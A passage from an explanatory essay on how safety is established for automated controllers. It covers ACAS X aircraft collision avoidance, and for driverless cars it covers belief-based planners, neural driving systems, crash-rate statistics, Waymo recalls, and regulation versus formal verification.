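| Changing altitude difference | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An engineer who ran one batch with a changing altitude difference would probably have found no failures, and an engineer who ran all 150 million might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

Unlike the search, the random encounters show how often near collisions occur. They were rare even though Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, so the networks may well have prevented far more collisions than they caused. But an average does not show whether a system sometimes causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened, as in the turn back into the intruder's path.

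### What won approval

The evidence that ACAS X is safe came from simulations, test flights and independent reviews. Regulators did not require a proof that it prevents every collision. Such a proof is impossible because two aircraft may already be too close when they detect each other.

For the simulations, researchers used nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States to build encounter models, which generate realistic encounters between aircraft. One part of a typical model samples the starting positions and speeds, and another samples how they change from second to second. The models also reproduce relationships in the data, such as that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.

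The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system reduces near collisions by 90%. Developers also count unnecessary alerts and reversals, because pilots may stop trusting a system that often distracts them or changes its advice.

Near collisions are so rare that ordinary simulation can take billions of runs to estimate their probability. Developers therefore use importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight, so that a type of encounter simulated at 1,000 times its real frequency counts as a thousandth. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a system could fail. Katz and colleagues name aircraft collision avoidance as one of the method's first uses, so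 reinforcement learning has helped to test such systems even though it did not produce the ACAS X table.

The developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulation and changes to its logic. They also flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests. The aircraft had to stay safely apart, so these tests could not measure collision risk directly, but they revealed performance problems and helped the team check its simulations. A later nine-month evaluation tested ACAS Xa in normal air traffic across the United States and led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

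Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers contributed to the published standard, which includes the logic as computer code. Independent groups also often evaluate collision avoidance systems. Once a system is in use, it broadcasts a report with every resolution advisory, and researchers and regulators analyse these reports for problems. Monitoring of TCAS helped the designers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

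Approval also depends on what happens if the system fails. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as "hazardous", its term for a severe failure. But the FAA accepts a higher probability of this failure than it usually does for hazardous failures, because air traffic controllers and the pilots' own lookout provide further protection. A control system that drives a car alone does not have these protections.

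### Approved but not yet flying

US approval of the equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. In March 2022, the FAA stopped accepting applications for new designs of TCAS II, the type of TCAS on airliners. But Maggard reported in September 2023 that no manufacturer had applied for certification of an ACAS Xa system. The European Union has allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS since March 2025, though EUROCONTROL wrote the following month that it was unclear when the first aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe.

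The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that the FAA will require ACAS Xa only on entirely new types of airliner, so it may not enter service until 2035–2040 unless Congress intervenes. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, around 2029.

The collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, increased the pressure to act faster. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to aircraft descending below 900 feet. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limit. Lowering the limit to 300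 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

People chose the low-altitude limit separately from the optimised table. The limit reduces nuisance alerts, but it also blocks the table's advice below it, however good that advice is.

The safety board now recommends ACAS X for both new and existing airliners. The Senate and the House of Representatives have each passed a bill that addresses it, but AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that they had not agreed on a final version by the August 2026 recess. The Senate bill calls for an action plan, and the House bill calls for a committee to consider which aircraft should have ACAS Xa, but neither would immediately make it compulsory.

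### How much depended on planning

Much of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulated encounters, flight tests and monitoring. These methods measure what a system does, regardless of how it chooses its actions, so they would be just as useful for another kind of controller. TCAS, which uses handwritten rules, went through similar evaluations, and a neural policy could too.

Planning with an explicit model helped most by making the system easier to change. If ACAS X alerts too often, its developers can raise the penalty for an alert and compute a new table, instead of rewriting rules that affect one another. Manufacturers can then install the new table without translating a new set of rules into code. But the developers could not predict how a new table would perform without rerunning the simulations, which is why tuning took so long.

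The table also made the exhaustive check by Jeannin and colleagues possible, but this advantage comes mainly from having few inputs. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, whatever its size or design. Their method could therefore also check a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning if it used the same few variables. The method would not work for images, which have too many possible values even after rounding.

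Optimality guarantees contributed little to ACAS X. QMDP does not guarantee an optimal policy for the POMDP, and the developers judged the system by its risk ratio and alerts rather than by how close it came to the best possible expected reward.

Katz and colleagues argue that alternatives such as deep reinforcement learning are "often brittle" and need careful tuning to be safe. They know the problem well, so their view is a reason for caution, but some of them helped to design ACAS X, which also needed careful tuning. A fairer comparison would train a deep reinforcement learning policy on the same encounter models as ACAS X, with the same variables and costs, and then apply the same tests to both systems.

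Even in aviation, the number of inputs is small only if other aircraft carry transponders. Gliders and ultralights may not, so detecting them requires radar or cameras. Katz and colleagues describe these sensors as difficult to model, but a planner needs a sensor model to turn readings into a belief.

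## Cars on public roads

Pedestrians and cyclists carry no transponders, so a car must use its own sensors to detect them and estimate how they are moving. Belief-based planners have driven real vehicles, but other software handled the detection and motion estimation. The best-documented driverless taxis at the end of 2026 rely mainly on large neural networks trained partly on recorded driving and partly by reinforcement learning.

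### Belief-based planners on real vehicles

In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) used the DESPOT planner to control the speed of a golf cart on a busy university plaza in Singapore. The hidden variable was each pedestrian's intention, which they modelled as a goal such as a shop, a bus stop or standing still. Whenever a pedestrian moved, the system used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that fitted the movement. Three times a second, the planner chose whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down.

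In one test, a pedestrian walking near the cart stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" soon became his most probable intention, but the cart kept slowing down because the belief was still uncertain and a wrong guess could have injured him. It sped up and passed him only once the belief was strong.

Bai and colleagues simplified the planner's task considerably:

- A laser scanner and a camera detected the pedestrians, and the planner treated their measured positions as exact.
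- The planner considered only the six nearest people, even in a crowd of almost 30.
- A separate program chose the path and steered.
- The cart drove at no more than 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and braked automatically if anyone came within half a metre.

There were still about 10³¹ possible observations, but each was a short list of positions and speeds, so the observation model was trivial. The low speed also helped, because the cart moved only half a metre between decisions, whereas a car at 50 km/h would move 4.6 metres. A car at that speed would have to brake at about 20 times the acceleration of gravity to stop within half a metre.

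Bai and colleagues compared controllers in more than 10,000 simulated trials, because a real crowd never repeats itself exactly. The planner had a near-miss rate of 0.4% and reached its destination in 39 seconds, while a reactive controller had a near-miss rate of 1.9% and took 48 seconds. The reactive controller considered only the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it was a weak baseline. The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements and did not react to the cart.

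*Autonomous Driving among Many Pedestrians* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) improved the pedestrian model by including how people react to the vehicle and to one another. Other driving planners have also needed simplifications. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) lists short planning horizons and small sets of actions among the usual ones, and notes that many planners handle only one subtask, such as driving through an intersection.

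In *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a neural network predicts several possible paths for each road user, and the planner uses these predictions as its belief. The planner chooses among nine manoeuvres, each lasting two seconds, and looks eight seconds ahead, so there are only 9⁴, or 6,561, possible sequences. Like ACAS X, it uses QMDP, so it would not edge forward just to see past a parked van.

### What drives cars at the end of 2026

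Most companies that use neural networks to drive cars start with imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce what drivers did in recordings. This needs no reward and no dangerous trial and error. But a network trained only on good driving may be unable to recover from its own mistakes, which is one reason to add reinforcement learning in a simulator.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, combines both methods. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, laser and radar data, and another that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third component uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. Training can adjust all these parts together, as in an end-to-end system. Unlike a pure end-to-end policy, the system also outputs explicit objects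 and road features, which other software can check. Waymo long relied on recordings of human driving, and now also uses data from its driverless trips and reinforcement learning in simulation. The post does not mention a POMDP or a belief update.

Tesla's design is closer to a single network. In 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced most of the handwritten driving code with a network that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla trained it mainly on recordings of human driving, and has since described reinforcement learning in a learned simulator as a further step. The version available to customers in 2025 required a person to supervise it.

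The British company Wayve began with reinforcement learning. Kendall and colleagues, who worked there at the time, took a day to teach a small car to follow a lane. Wayve kept the end-to-end approach, but its later systems have learned largely from recorded driving. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software for driver assistance starting in its 2027 financial year.

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, publishes a family of driving models called Alpamayo. Its 2025 paper on an early version, Alpamayo-R1, describes imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for sound reasoning and for actions that agree with it. The version announced in August 2026 has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry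 conference in Japan. The model can explain its actions in words. Rewarding agreement between reasoning and actions should make these explanations more reliable, but it does not guarantee that they are faithful.

None of these four companies describes a system trained by deep reinforcement learning alone, so the record of their cars on the road is only indirect evidence about end-to-end deep reinforcement learning. Waymo's crash rate, for example, can show that a mostly learned system drives well, but not which part of its training is responsible. Systems trained by deep reinforcement learning alone do exist in research. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of Roach, which learned in simulation from a top-down view of the true positions of everything around it. The paper classes three other well-known research systems, TransFuser, UniAD and LAV, as imitation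 learning with additional training targets for perception.

### A second system to check the first

Waymo argues against relying on one network, warning in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". A Waymo vice president made a similar argument about competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it also applies it in its own cars, where a separate layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

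NVIDIA runs a conventional driving system and a reasoning model side by side. Each proposes a path, and a third component evaluates both and picks one. According to 日経ビジネス電子版, a PwC consultant told a conference that combinations of rules and end-to-end AI had become the mainstream design.

A check on following distance shows what such a rule can guarantee. Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a rule of this kind in 2017. In a simplified form, the car must keep a gap of at least

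v t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is its own speed, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the reaction time, b is the braking it can achieve and B is the hardest braking the other car can achieve. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 15 + 75 − 56, or about 34 metres. A car that keeps this gap and brakes when it must will not hit the one in front, no matter which network controls it. But if worn tyres reduce b to 4 m/s², the car needs 71 metres, and a check that still assumes 6 will approve a dangerous gap.

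A second system that checks the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the main network proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles, and the checker misses one such path in 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. But if half the dangerous paths arise because neither system has detected an obstacle, the checker misses all of those, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 200,000 miles. Waymo describes its checking layer as "AI-based", so the layer may enforce exact limits using inexact information about the road.

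A checker also needs a safe alternative when it rejects a path. The golf cart could always stop, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo has published the largest record, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for all human drivers in those areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The table includes every collision that a Waymo was in, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports.

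| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. With three serious crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure. The adjustments do not explain the differences either. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

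The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than expected from human drivers, while front-to-rear crashes were 48% less frequent.

Waymo wrote the analysis, but used crash reports that US law requires and methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. A more important limitation is the comparison group, which includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. The result therefore does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, produced with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Newer cars are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but this study did not limit the comparison to attentive drivers either.

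The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a separate analysis. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The figures therefore describe how this system performs on mapped city streets with remote staff available to assist it.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that 271 million miles are barely enough to compare death rates. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

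The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put the national rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. A driverless fleet would need to drive 238 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The national rate fell to about 1.20 in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025, which raises the requirement to 250 million and then 283 million miles.

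After a single death, the test needs many more miles, even if the driverless car did not cause the death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. If this death counts, the bound becomes 4.74/n, and matching the 2024 rate takes 395 million miles. Excluding it because another driver was at fault would make the comparison unfair to human drivers, since the national rate includes people who died through no fault of their own.

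A fleet can also fail the test while being much safer than people. If its true death rate were half the 2024 human rate, it would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles. The mileage needed for a reliable comparison depends mainly on how much safer the fleet really is:

- If its death rate is a fifth of the human rate, 525 million miles give an 87% chance of showing that it is safer.
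- If its death rate is only 20% below the human rate, an 80% chance requires about 12 billion miles.

The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

### Why a software change weakens the evidence

These calculations treat the fleet as one driver with a fixed accident rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company argues that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and that dividing the data would leave too few miles to analyse each one. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the programme's safety record so far, but the result is much weaker evidence about the safety of the latest version.

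Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. The upper bound on its rate is 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.21. To show that it matches human drivers, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash and about 250 million without a death. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need almost a year to drive 250 million miles, and its developers would probably have changed the software by then.

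The pooled figure may also hide a bad version. If the latest 10 million miles had been no safer than average human driving, they would have added about two serious crashes. With five serious crashes instead of three, the pooled rate would still be 91% below the human rate.

Evidence from before an update keeps some value, because successive versions share much of their design and training data. But to rely on it, engineers have to argue that the update did not make anything important worse. The earlier mileage alone cannot establish this, but simulation and tests on recorded situations can support the argument.

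### Failures that returned after a fix

Recalls are better evidence about predictability than average crash rates, because they describe particular failures and attempts to correct them. Three of Waymo's recalls each involved a different problem.

In the first, cars that had stopped or were about to stop for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said that it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

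The second recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA (2026), cars on faster roads might detect a lane too flooded to cross but slow down instead of stopping. The error was in the car's response, after it had detected the danger.

The third recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's explanation was less specific. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April 2026, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributes the failures to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". With a planner's log, engineers would be able to tell these explanations apart, because the first is a fault in the decision and the second is a wrong belief.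 Waymo may have done this internally and left it out of the recall report, which is a brief legal document.

By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets, the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

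The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. A separate recall of the same size concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

The closed-lane incidents from October onwards caused no collisions or injuries. Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the June update, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether the update reduced the rate of such incidents. The incidents do show that the developers could not reliably predict how their correction would work on the road. Changing handwritten rules can have unexpected effects too, as the history of TCAS shows, so this problem is not specific to neural networks.

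In these incidents, seven cars made similar mistakes on one day because they ran the same software and met similar conditions. The usual confidence intervals for crash statistics are based on the assumption that events occur independently. If a rare condition can cause several crashes at once, those intervals are too narrow.

Tesla's supervised system drew similar scrutiny in October 2025, when NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that cars using it had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Any crash rate for that system measures the software and the supervising driver together, so it cannot be compared directly with Waymo's.

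### What regulators and standards require

The main rules focus on how the manufacturer manages risk, what tests it has done and what happens in service. None of them requires a formal proof that a car will drive safely, or a controller whose individual decisions people can interpret. Regulators could avoid some of the problems described above by requiring proof of safety before a car goes on the road.

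Much of this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the United Nations' approach to automated driving, assessors combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. A newer rule for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185, should take effect in 2027, according to 日経ビジネス電子版. Such regulations apply in Europe and Japan but not in the United States.

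National and regional rules differ in who approves a car and when:

- The European Union has had a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022.
- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a standard of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.
- In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California based its freeway ban on what the cars had repeatedly done and did not have to establish why.

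In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for AI components, show that the training and test data are suitable, and build a safety argument from the results. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is provisional and must later become a full standard or lapse. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the document.

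ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges a situation, which fits the flooded lanes well. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. It recommends formal verification for software in its two highest risk classes, but developers can use other methods if they justify them.

Readable logs and proofs can therefore strengthen a safety case, but they are not required. Regulators do not automatically favor planners for approval or ban neural networks.

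### The case for miles and the case for proofs

Supporters of statistical evidence can point out that road data include the effects of everything the engineers left out of their models. If an unusual reflection causes a camera error or a pedestrian behaves in a way nobody imagined, the resulting crash is still counted. As in aviation, the method works for any kind of controller. For common outcomes such as injury crashes, it can provide strong evidence of a benefit, as Waymo's record does.

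Events such as entering a closed lane are much more frequent than fatal crashes, so they can reveal a problem to regulators sooner, as they did in California. However, counting them is useful only if someone has identified them as dangerous and the company reports them.

The strongest argument for structural guarantees is that they can cover situations that have not yet occurred and can remain valid after a software update. If a car's main network changes but a verified checker stays the same, the checker's proof still applies. Engineers must confirm that the checker's inputs and assumptions are still valid, but they don't need another 250 million miles of driving to know that it will reject an unsafe following distance.

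Researchers are trying to extend such guarantees to networks that steer from camera images. The usual proofs cover small changes to pixels, but a set of images large enough to include a night-time view also contains images that no camera could produce. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) instead describes how poor visibility changes an image and computes bounds on the steering for the resulting set of images. It then uses the car's dynamics to relate the bound for one image to the car's movement.

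The last step is essential because small steering errors add up. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles travels at 20 metres per second with its front wheels half a degree off. It will be about 0.6 metres off its intended path after one second and 2.5 metres off if the error lasts two seconds, which is enough to leave the lane. A proof for single images therefore has to show that such errors either stay very small or do not last.

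Even that proof would cover only the kinds of poor visibility described in its assumptions. Engineers could also prove that a checker never lets a car enter a lane marked as closed on the car's internal map. But that proof would not have helped on the freeways where Waymo's cars failed to recognise that a lane was closed.
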